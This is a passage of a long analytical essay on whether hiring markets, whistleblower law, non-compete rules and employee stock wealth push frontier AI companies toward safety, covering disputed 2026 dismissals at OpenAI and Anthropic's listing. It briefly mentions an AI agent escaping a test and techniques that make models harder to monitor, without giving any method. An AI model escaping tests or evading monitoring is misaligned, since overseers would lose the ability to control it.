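Whether such laws work can depend on small drafting choices. Congress protected whistleblowers at public companies in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron. By 2010, as Gitau and colleagues recount, the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress changed the law that year. The AI bill has a similar gap, because it does not clearly cover the staff of outside organisations that test a company's models under an unpaid partnership.

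### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang managed safety programmes and, according to the three, coined the term "pacing".

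OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. It later said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct by all three but gave no specific reasons. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

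The three replied on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answered the allegations they knew of:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter says he tried to follow policies that the company was still developing during the investigation.
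- **Balesni** had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to human monitors. The letter says that he consulted his managers, board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- **Wang** said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. The letter says that she had permission for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove the access, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

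All three denied giving The Information the material for a September article about techniques that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own work. They also said nobody at OpenAI had asked them about a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board.

OpenAI said it fired the three over how they had handled information. They say they acted within the company's norms at the time and doubt that this was the real reason. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

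Neither account is complete. The researchers have explained particular events but could not answer allegations they had never seen. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing more sensitive information or risking a lawsuit. But its claim that the policies were clear is hard to assess while it keeps the policies and the alleged violations private. Both sides could be partly right if the company enforced a real rule that it had not explained well to people doing unusual work.

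In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a document about safety with outside researchers after removing sensitive material, and that his criticism of the company's security had counted against him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not have helped Korbak much, because METR is a private nonprofit and the act protects disclosures to managers, officials and Congress. He would have had to show that OpenAI fired him for warning one of them.

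### The effect on colleagues

Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have made former coworkers afraid to speak and to work with outside experts as they used to. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". These claims are plausible, since people who are unsure what is allowed tend to avoid anything that might not be. But the claims come from people in a dispute with the company, and no independent survey has tested them.

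Some OpenAI employees were among the sources who told Mills in November about their fears over unreleased models. But speaking anonymously to a reporter doesn't show that employees feel safe, since frightened employees may prefer it to raising a concern with a manager who knows their name.

If staff raised fewer concerns internally or contacted METR less often, that would be better evidence of a chilling effect. OpenAI could measure both, but a fall in either could also mean that new safeguards had left staff with less to complain about.

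### When secrecy is justified

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. Competitors could use a leaked training method to move faster, which would hurt safety as well as profits. An account of how an agent escaped from a test could help someone attack a similar system. The Hugging Face investigation also involved another company's security. If safety staff shared whatever they thought important, managers might stop sharing information with them.

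None of this justifies a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts opinions more than secrets. Someone can say that a company is reckless without revealing how it trains a model, as Coxon did in September. OpenAI could release its former employees from their promises not to criticise it and still hold them to confidentiality.

Confidentiality is a harder problem because the evidence that would make a warning convincing is often secret. People can easily dismiss an engineer who says a test was unsafe without sharing the results, but publishing the results may help an attacker. Giving the evidence to a regulator with the expertise to understand it and a duty to protect it would solve much of this problem. Public disclosure could then remain a last resort, as it is under the European rules. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch runs, offers a more limited alternative by letting employees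 anonymously ask independent experts about a concern without revealing confidential information.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Writing such rules would take little effort and would also make the company's secrets easier to protect. The rules have become more urgent since Altman promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, because safety staff may soon be discussing unreleased models with the evaluators every day.

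## Does the market for talent reward safety?

Researchers who are afraid to criticise their employer can still work for another. If enough of them prefer a careful company, that company will find hiring easier, and its rivals will have a financial reason to become more careful too.

Economists use the term "compensating differential" for a difference in pay that makes up for a difference in how pleasant, safe or admirable two jobs are. Suppose a researcher has an offer of $2 million a year from a company she considers reckless, but would accept $1.7 million from one she considers careful. The careful company can hire her for up to $300,000 less than its rival, or it can match the $2 million and choose from stronger candidates.

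The size of this advantage depends on how many people the company needs. If 30 researchers would accept $1.7 million and another 170 would want $2 million, a careful company with 20 jobs can fill them all at the lower salary. If it grows to 100 jobs, it must hire at least 70 people who want $2 million. Unless it pays colleagues differently for the same work, it then has to pay everyone $2 million and loses the saving. The 30 may still be harder for rivals to poach.

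Shared beliefs can also replace some financial incentives. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, a 2005 paper on bodies such as schools and charities, Besley and Ghatak argued that an organisation has less need for strong incentives if its staff believe in its mission. Someone who cares about safety testing will probably do it properly without a bonus. But they warned that matching staff to a mission can also entrench resistance to change. That resistance would help if the shared mission were caution, because managers would struggle to abandon it, but it would do harm if staff believed their company must win the race.

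### Experiments on responsible employers

There is good experimental evidence that some workers will accept less money from an employer they think well of. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) hired people for short online jobs without telling them they were in a study. She told a random subset about the employer's social responsibility, then recorded the pay each person would accept. On Elance, a freelance marketplace, those who got the information bid 44% less for the same job. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do very small tasks, the average effect was marginal, but the best performers responded much more, giving up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded.

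For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a real data-entry company. They advertised in 12 American cities and randomly varied what they told more than 1,100 job seekers about the wage and the company's good works. Raising the offer from $11 to $15 an hour increased applications by about 32%, and describing the company as socially responsible increased them by about 24%. The people this description attracted also worked faster and more accurately, so each unit of output cost roughly 25% less.

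In a later experiment, reported in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), List and Momeni hired more than 3,000 people and found that 20% more of them shirked their main task when the employer advertised its good works. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which doing good in one respect makes people feel entitled to behave worse in another.

These results are a poor guide to how much a frontier AI researcher would give up. A freelancer who bids 44% less for a $250 job gives up $110, while the same percentage of a $2 million salary is $880,000 a year. But rich people may care less about another million dollars than about what they are helping to build, so they might give up a larger share.

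A more important difference than pay is that typing data is the same task whether or not the employer is responsible, while caution at an AI company changes the work itself. It can mean slower releases and less computing power for a researcher's own project. Someone may sincerely want a careful employer and still dislike working for one.

Burbano's workers may not have been especially altruistic, either. Her survey suggests they took the message as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. An AI researcher could read a safety policy the same way, as a sign that managers listen to staff and keep their promises about shares. That would help a careful company recruit, but it would also help any other company that seemed considerate.

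### Who leaves and where they go

The best-known figures on AI companies come from the venture capital firm SignalFire. Its 2025 retention figures measure how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still with the same company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic had kept 80% of them. Engineers were also eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and for Google DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1.

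SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) does not update these figures for individual companies. More recent data come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's ratios of hires to departures.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires for each departure (Zeki, in Nolan) |
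|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Both sets of figures are biased in favour of fast-growing companies. SignalFire's researchers said they expected some of the movement towards Anthropic because it was "the hot new startup", while DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving team for others to recruit from. A company that doubles in size will also make many hires for each departure, even if its staff are no more loyal than anyone else's.

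Zeki puts average annual growth in research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If each company began a year with 1,000 such people and grew at its average rate, the ratios in the table imply that Anthropic would lose about 72 people and OpenAI about 206. These numbers are approximate because they combine a growth rate averaged over several years with a ratio from one year, but they suggest that Anthropic retained its researchers better even after allowing for growth.

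DeepMind's position has changed the most. In the second quarter of 2023 it hired about 12 people for each one who left, six times the recent ratio. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, more than to any other destination. This is weak evidence that the market rewards safety, because 21% went to Meta, whose chief executive argues against delaying new models, and 14% went to OpenAI.

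### Meta's offers in 2025

Meta's hiring in the summer of 2025 came close to testing how much money it takes to move AI researchers. Mark Zuckerberg personally recruited for a new superintelligence team. According to Fortune (2025), the median research scientist at Meta earned around $400,000 a year, while Ruoming Pang, a former Apple executive, reportedly got a package worth $200 million over several years. Spread over four years, that would be $50 million a year, or about 125 times the median.

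Many people refused Meta's offers. Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*, reported that Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least ten. It had also hired at least two people from Anthropic, both of whom had worked at Meta for years. Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of the roughly 50 employees of Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. One of its co-founders, Andrew Tulloch, turned down a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous". According to NDTV, Wired reported that others at Thinking Machines were offered $200 million to $500 million, and that none of them had accepted.

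Some of these refusals did not last. Tulloch joined Meta that October. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, rejected $125 million and then accepted $250 million after Zuckerberg met him, according to Oneindia. An outsider who sees only the first refusal can't tell whether the researcher is acting on principle or negotiating.

*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) quotes an interview in which Amodei said that some of his staff "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". He saw their refusals as proof that they believed in the mission, and argued that Meta was trying to buy something money can't buy, "alignment with the mission". Anthropic did not raise anyone's pay in response to Meta's offers. It assigns each recruit a level with fixed pay and does not negotiate.

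Sam Altman made much the same boast about OpenAI, saying that none of its best people had gone. So researchers could be loyal to a mission without working for the company with the strongest reputation for safety. According to Jin and Hagey, the OpenAI researchers who stayed preferred a smaller employer, didn't want their work to serve an advertising business and thought their company was closest to building artificial general intelligence, a reason that favours whichever company is ahead.

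Staying could also be the better financial choice. A researcher who turned down $100 million from Meta would come out ahead if accepting meant giving up $10 million of Anthropic shares that later rose more than tenfold. Anthropic's valuation rose several times over before its 2026 listing. Its employees were well placed to guess that it would rise, though they could not have known.

### Why researchers say they move

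Researchers and recruiters rarely put safety first when they explain these moves. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) lists pay, shares in companies about to go public, computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to choose a technical approach. It adds that status and ideological differences can matter as much as money. Some researchers also want to earn as much as possible before AI takes over more of their work.

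Three current and two former DeepMind employees gave Nolan similar reasons for the departures there. They cited rivals' cash offers, low morale, the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing research and moved people from open-ended science to products. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

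None of that criticises DeepMind for being careless. Frustration at being behind may even draw people towards a faster and less cautious company. Five people can't speak for everyone at DeepMind, but their account fits the data better than the explanation that researchers generally left for safety reasons, because it explains why so many went to Meta.

Prominent researchers' moves between companies are hard to interpret. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026 and that the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic two days later. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of his start-up's team. Two of Jumper's colleagues from AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, soon followed him to Anthropic. A preference for safety could explain Jumper's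 choice, but so could many other motives, and his colleagues may simply have wanted to keep working with him.

People who care most about safety may leave the frontier companies altogether, so a more careful rival would not gain from their departure. *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (2026), by the Chinese writer 经叔, summarises a New York Magazine article based on interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some feared losing control of the technology, others objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside. They had known about the dangers when they joined but later lost trust in the companies' leaders. The magazine chose these people because they had left, so their reasons are probably not typical.

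Nobody seems to have published a proper survey of why frontier researchers change jobs. Without one, the timing and direction of their moves could help distinguish between the explanations.

| If researchers mainly want | Moves should | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Follow changes in companies' safety policies | No public data detailed enough to show it |
| Share gains | Favour companies about to list and slow down afterwards | DeepMind staff and Axios both mention shares |
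| To be at the leading company | Follow the best models, whatever the safety policy | OpenAI and DeepMind staff mention it |
| Freedom to do research | Follow changes in publishing rules and product work | DeepMind's decline coincided with such changes |
| Particular colleagues | Come in groups | Two of Jumper's colleagues followed him |

After Anthropic's listing in November 2026, new recruits can no longer expect the gains that early employees made. If the company continues to attract and keep researchers as easily as before, hope of a fortune becomes a weaker explanation for why they join and stay.

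Some evidence suggests that companies believe safety affects recruitment. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI investor who said that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. One investor's opinion is weak evidence, but managers who share it have a reason to act on it even if it is mistaken.

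### When careful people gather in one company

Even a market that rewarded safety perfectly might not reduce the overall danger, because a careful company usually hires its safety-minded staff from a less careful one. Suppose Company A and Company B each have 100 researchers, of whom 30 are safety-minded. If 20 safety-minded researchers move from A to B, their share falls to 10 out of 80 (12.5%) at A and rises to 50 out of 120 (about 42%) at B, but the two companies together still employ 60.

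Whether the risk falls depends on how those people reduce it and on how many companies could cause a catastrophe. In the last two rows below, each company starts with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it gets far enough. After the move, A's chance rises to 30% and B's falls to 12%.

| Hypothetical assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each safety-minded researcher has a 5% chance of catching a dangerous flaw | Each company misses 21% of its flaws | A misses 60%, B misses 8% |
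| A company accepts a costly safety rule once 40% of its researchers insist on it | Neither accepts it | B accepts it |
| Only the company that wins the race can cause a catastrophe, and B's chance of winning rises from 50% to 60% | 20% risk | 19.2% risk |
| Either company can cause a catastrophe, independently of the other | 36% risk | 38.4% risk |

The first row shows the harm from losing internal critics. One person looking for flaws makes a large difference at a company that has few such people, but adds little at a company that already has 49. If both companies have the same number of flaws, the average share they miss rises from 21% to about 34%. The second row shows what a careful company can gain, since 50 people together may win something that 30 could not.

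The last two rows account for much of the disagreement about sorting. If the outcome depends on who builds the most powerful system first, sorting helps as long as it puts the careful company far enough ahead. With these figures, B's chance of winning must exceed about 56%. If any frontier company could cause a disaster by itself, the least careful one matters most, and sorting makes that company worse.

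The summer 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were not catastrophes, but they support the assumption that more than one company can cause serious harm, at least with current systems. They don't rule out one company later getting so far ahead that only its choices matter.

Researchers who stayed at OpenAI seem to have had some influence. They and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a bill on independent audits in California. Greg Brockman also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to political backlash and safety incidents. Still, if these researchers had moved to Anthropic a year earlier,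 they would have had less chance to influence OpenAI and would have joined a company where plenty of people already agreed with them.

When safety-minded researchers gather at one company, their beliefs can also change. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, built up an internal research infrastructure team and left in 2026. *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (新智元, 2026) describes his letter to former colleagues, in which he wrote that he was no longer sure the world was better off because Anthropic existed, though he still thought the founders had been sincere. He argued that once people believe their company will do more good than its rivals, getting ahead starts to look like a good deed. By his account, it was easy to justify relaxing a safety limit to keep up, but very hard to get decisions approved if they might leave Anthropic behind.

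According to 新智元, this produced an unspoken rule at Anthropic to think as badly as possible of competitors, especially OpenAI. Sorting could strengthen that habit. People who left OpenAI because they distrusted it bring useful knowledge of how it works, but they are more likely to have a low opinion of it than the colleagues who stayed. A company full of such people may become too confident that it is the careful one, and that belief is the weakest premise in the race argument.

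This is one former employee's account, and colleagues who stayed would probably describe the company differently. But it suggests that having many safety-minded employees is not enough to make a company careful if most of them have concluded that safety requires winning.

### Non-compete agreements and paid notice

The market can reward a careful company only if researchers are free to join it. A non-compete agreement bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a set time. Fortune reported in 2025 that AI companies were using "strict noncompetes" along with very high pay to keep elite researchers.

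How well non-compete agreements work depends on where people live. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, refuses to enforce almost all of them, including those signed in other states. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck down the rule and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025. English courts will enforce a non-compete if it is reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain and paid them during that time.

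Some employers get a similar result with a long notice period, known in Britain as garden leave, during which the employee receives a salary but stays at home. The researcher loses little money, but a year away makes their knowledge much less relevant because AI changes so quickly.

Both arrangements weaken a threat to leave. In the earlier example of 40 key researchers, refusing a request raised each one's chance of leaving by 25 percentage points, for an expected loss of $300 million at $30 million per departure. Suppose a year's delay makes most of what a departing researcher knows useless to a rival, which reduces the cost of each departure to $20 million, including the researcher's pay for that year. If the prospect of an idle year also reduces the added chance of leaving to 15 percentage points, the expected loss falls to $120 million. A safety measure costing $100 million would still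 be worth granting, but one costing $150 million no longer would.

There is evidence that non-competes keep people in their jobs. Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old law. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that inventors there then changed employers less often. The effect was strongest among those with narrow technical specialities, which people who lead very large training runs also have.

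A non-compete does much less to stop someone from leaving in protest than from joining a rival. A researcher who resigns to join a nonprofit, advise a government or study philosophy isn't competing with anyone. So these agreements mostly hinder moves to more careful rivals, and those moves are how the market is supposed to reward safety. Garden leave can also delay a public warning, because the person is still an employee and owes the company loyalty and confidentiality. By the time the leave ends, the model they wanted to warn about may have been on sale for months.

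These restrictions might still reduce risk. They slow the spread of training methods between companies, which could slow the race a little. They also keep some critics at companies that need them, though companies can more easily ignore critics who can't credibly threaten to leave.

Californian employers have to protect their knowledge in other ways, such as suing over trade secrets. According to Axios, more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple has accused OpenAI of using Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. Such lawsuits can make people more careful about what they take with them but rarely stop them from moving. Researchers in San Francisco can therefore make a much stronger threat to join a rival than their colleagues in London.

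### Being careful and looking careful

Job seekers can react only to what they can see of an employer. In the hiring experiments, workers read a short message about the employer and had little way to check it. Candidates for AI jobs are better informed, since many have friends at the companies, but they usually can't see test results for unreleased models. A company's reputation should therefore affect whom it can hire, while its actual conduct should matter more to who stays.

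A company that looks more careful than it is would attract safety-minded people and then disappoint them. Anthropic's low departure rate in 2025 suggests this was not happening there on a large scale, although its fast-rising shares would also have kept disappointed employees from leaving.

Anthropic's later record gives little sign that researchers punish a company for weakening its promises. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to halt development. Jumper and his two colleagues joined that summer, and the company was still the main destination for people leaving DeepMind over the year to August. These researchers may not have cared about the pledge, or they may have thought Anthropic was still more careful than the alternatives. Competition for staff rewards a company for being better than its rivals, so companies that all lower their standards together may not lose anyone.

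Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety, but it does not obviously pay less as a result. The Next Web reports that it pays the highest salaries in AI. It might have to pay even more without that reputation, but no public data show how much. Because Anthropic pays everyone at the same level the same, any reward for safety is more likely to be better recruits than a lower wage bill.

Candidates also have reasons to appear more committed to safety than they are. Anthropic gives every applicant a culture interview. One applicant told Mills that the interviewer had asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Another, writing anonymously online, recalled saying they would be unhappy and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Some candidates for AI jobs pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews.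 A question with such an obvious right answer can screen out people who are unusually honest about money while letting through those who prepared. Amodei reportedly worries that newcomers are coming for the money, which suggests that the interview does not screen out everyone with that motive.

It is hard to tell when a company has made a sacrifice. Anthropic lost government contracts when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but its Claude app then reached the top of the American app charts. Mills notes that such choices may not have reduced Anthropic's revenue overall. A job candidate who admires the refusal can't know whether Anthropic would have refused if customers had been indifferent.

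Researchers could make appearances matter less by asking for facts before they accept a job. They could ask how long the company tested its last three models before release, how much of its computing power went to safety research, and when managers last delayed a launch because of a test result. The most sought-after candidates are well placed to insist on answers, since a company offering them millions of dollars is unlikely to withdraw the offer over a question. A company with a good record would gain by answering, so candidates could reasonably treat a refusal as a bad sign.

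## Do stock wealth and changing company priorities weaken the check?

A researcher who joins a careful company may come to doubt it years later, when much of their pay is in shares. Those shares can discourage the researcher from resigning and, for different reasons, from speaking out. But selling them can also give the researcher enough money to do either.

### What it costs to leave or to speak

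An employee who resigns normally loses all their unvested shares, whether or not they say anything in public. They normally keep their vested shares, but until they can sell them, the value of those shares depends on what investors think of the company. Employees who criticise the company publicly could therefore lose money, even after they have left.

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic received 400,000 restricted stock units that vest evenly over four years, and was halfway through when the company listed at $83 a share. The researcher then had $16.6 million in vested shares and the same amount unvested. The table compares the cost of each choice at the listing with its cost a year later, when the researcher has sold every vested share. It assumes that a public warning lowers the share price by 2%, the price is otherwise steady and the company grants no more shares.

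| Hypothetical choice | Cost at the listing | Cost a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Resign quietly | $16.6 million | $8.3 million |
| Warn the public and keep the job | $0.7 million | $0.2 million |
| Warn the public and lose the job | $16.9 million | $8.3 million |

At the listing, resigning costs this researcher 25 times as much as speaking. This probably overstates the cost of speaking, because it assumes a 2% fall in the share price. That would cut $30 billion from the value of a $1.5 trillion company, and few warnings could do that. The main financial risk of speaking is being fired and losing the unvested shares.

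A lower share price also hurts colleagues. A 2% fall would cost Anthropic's employees about $4.6 billion in total, or nearly $880,000 each on average. An employee willing to give up their own money for a principle may still hesitate to reduce their colleagues' wealth, and may expect to be unpopular afterwards.

Jacob Coxon had no vested shares when he resigned, so he gave up all his equity by leaving but put none at risk by speaking out. Evan Hubinger, by contrast, had been at Anthropic for several years and was keeping his job when he replied that Coxon was correct, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time, but the prospect of a lower share price did not stop Hubinger from speaking.

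### What Anthropic's employees own

Anthropic's employees held about $232 billion of equity at the listing price, an average of $44 million each. That average excludes the seven founders, according to *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026), and the share counts support that. Each founder owned about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), so at $83 a share the founders' holdings were worth another $139 billion.

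A few hundred people held a large part of the employees' $232 billion. Fore cites an estimate by the investment firm Hill that 598 employees other than the founders had at least $100 million each. Cameron reports Hill's estimate that up to 2,800 had more than $10 million. If both estimates are right, those 598 employees owned at least $60 billion, more than a quarter of the total. The 2,500 or so with less than $10 million owned at most $25 billion, about 11%. A typical employee may therefore have had much less than $44 million.

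These figures come from a model, and other estimates differ. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) cites a CNBC report that at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more. The totals also combine vested and unvested awards, so they do not show how much an average employee would lose by resigning.

The lock-up lets employees other than the founders sell shares in stages. The dates and percentages below come from Fore and from Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

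| Stage | Share of holdings | Value for an average holding of $44 million |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading, 19 November 2026 | Up to 10% | $4.4 million |
| After the 2026 results | 35% more | $15.4 million |
| By mid-May 2027 at the latest | The rest | $24.2 million |

The dollar amounts assume a price of $83 and ignore tax. Nobody can sell shares that have not vested, so someone who joined in October 2026 may have had nothing to sell on the first day.

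Former employees are also subject to the lock-up. EconoTimes reports that up to 316 million shares held by current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could go on sale on the first day. At $83 each, those shares were worth about $26 billion. Someone who left Anthropic in the summer could therefore have most of their savings in its shares until the following spring.

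Canelakes reports that the founders have a longer lock-up of up to a year, although they may be able to sell some shares after about 180 days.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI is still a private company, so its staff rely on it to arrange share sales. In October 2025 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a valuation of $500 billion. OpenAI had authorised sales of more than $10 billion, so some people chose to keep shares they could have sold. Press reports before the sale said that people could sell only shares they had held for at least two years.

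OpenAI has reduced the equity that new employees give up by leaving early. They once had to work there for a year before any of it vested. The company cut this to six months in 2025 and dropped the waiting period altogether that December, according to the Wall Street Journal. The newspaper reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff the change would encourage new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before they had earned any shares. The change also helps anyone who gives a safety warning in their first few months, though Simo may not have had this in mind, but it does little for a researcher with three years of vesting left.

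Anthropic's listing makes its employees more independent than OpenAI's. Once the lock-up ends, they can sell their shares on the stock exchange, so managers can no longer punish critics by leaving them out of a share sale. The 2002 law on whistleblowers at public companies also now covers Anthropic's employees, which would help a researcher who believed the company was misleading investors about the safety of its models.

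However, insider-trading law forbids employees to sell shares while they have important information that investors lack. A researcher who discovers a serious hidden failure might have to keep their shares until the company discloses it, so employees with the most alarming knowledge may find it especially hard to protect themselves financially before they speak out.

### Stock options and silence at misreporting companies

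Some evidence suggests that companies with something to hide use equity to discourage whistleblowing. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), by Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal, examines stock options granted to employees other than top executives at American companies accused of misstating their finances.

The three researchers found that companies that were misreporting granted ordinary employees more stock options during that time than similar companies not accused of it. Among the misreporting companies, those that avoided whistleblowing allegations had granted more options than those that faced them. The researchers concluded that options gave employees a reason to keep quiet.

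The study does not prove that options caused the silence. Overstating profits inflates a company's share price, which makes options attractive to employees and a cheap way to pay them. Companies with contented staff might also grant more options and have fewer whistleblowers. The researchers could study only misreporting that came to light, so their sample leaves out the companies that were most successful at keeping employees quiet.

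The result may also apply less strongly to Anthropic, because its employees' options let them buy shares at far below the current price. Companies usually grant options at the share price of the day. If that price is $80 and rises to $83, an employee who uses the option gains $3 a share, and a 2% fall in the price would wipe out more than half of that gain. Anthropic's employees could buy at $2.91 on average, so the same fall would reduce their gain by only about 2%. An employee whose gain depends on a small rise in the price has much more reason to fear bad news than one whose gain is already large.

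Financial misreporting also differs from AI risk in what investors already know. Employees at companies that misreported their finances knew that exposure would probably bring down the share price, because investors had been paying for profits that did not exist. Anthropic's investors already know that some of its staff think AI could kill everyone, and Lichtenberg notes that the company's own filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An employee who repeats this warning tells investors little that is new. An employee who reveals a failed test or a hidden incident could do much more damage to the share price, and the public needs these disclosures most.

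### Wealth and the freedom to leave

Employees who have sold enough shares no longer need their salaries. Someone with $5 million in the bank can join a nonprofit, advise a government without pay or spend two years out of work after a dispute. Another $5 million changes their life much less than the first did, so the company has to offer more and more to keep them.

Research on lotteries suggests that most people do not stop working when they become richer. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues found that Swedish winners reduced their annual earnings by about 1% of the prize. But few lottery prizes compare with the holdings of Anthropic's early employees, and lottery winners do not usually worry, as some AI researchers do, that their work might help to end civilisation.

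Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) is closer to Anthropic's case. It compares American technology companies that went public with others that filed to do so and then withdrew. Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index after filing to separate the effect of going public from other differences between the companies. Those that went public lost skilled inventors, and the inventors who stayed produced less influential patents, but the companies also attracted new inventors.

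The same thing could happen at Anthropic, and it might weaken the check even if wealth made every employee freer. The early employees mostly came from the AI safety community and tend to own the most shares. The people best able to leave may therefore include many of those most likely to object from inside, as Hirschman feared.

On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility of a wave of departures. There was no public sign of one by early December. 新智元 wrote on 6 December that the people who had chosen to leave Anthropic could almost be counted on one hand. Its subject, the engineer Shaya Zarkesh, had left about three months earlier, so the listing did not free him to go. If he kept any vested shares, they were still locked up when he published his criticism.

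The lack of departures is weak evidence so far, because only two and a half weeks had passed since the listing and most shares still could not be sold.

### Pledging the shares to charity

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the company's equity donation programme, according to Canelakes. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring in another $53 billion from the company at a share price of $95.

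A pledge weakens the selfish reason for staying quiet, because a fall in the share price no longer reduces the donor's own fortune. But it may create an unselfish reason. If an early employee pledges $10 million of shares and Anthropic adds $30 million, a scandal that lowers the price by 10% would cost the charities $4 million. An employee who believes this money would save hundreds of lives has to weigh those lives against the uncertain benefit of a warning.

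Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth about $112 billion at the listing price. Canelakes points out that Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing. The pledges may be sincere, but the founders keep their financial interest while they still own the shares and can change their minds.

The donations could also change who can criticise AI companies from outside. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes nonprofits in fields from global health to animal welfare preparing to compete for the money. Some donors will presumably support AI safety too, and their money could pay for jobs outside the industry, which would make it easier to resign. But a research group that scrutinised Anthropic while funded by gifts of Anthropic shares would itself have a reason to want the share price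 to stay high.

### Fast growth and a founding culture

A company's priorities can shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 300 of a company's 500 employees (60%) put safety first. The company then hires 4,800 more people, of whom only 20% share that priority. It now has 1,260 employees who put safety first, but they make up about 24% of the staff.

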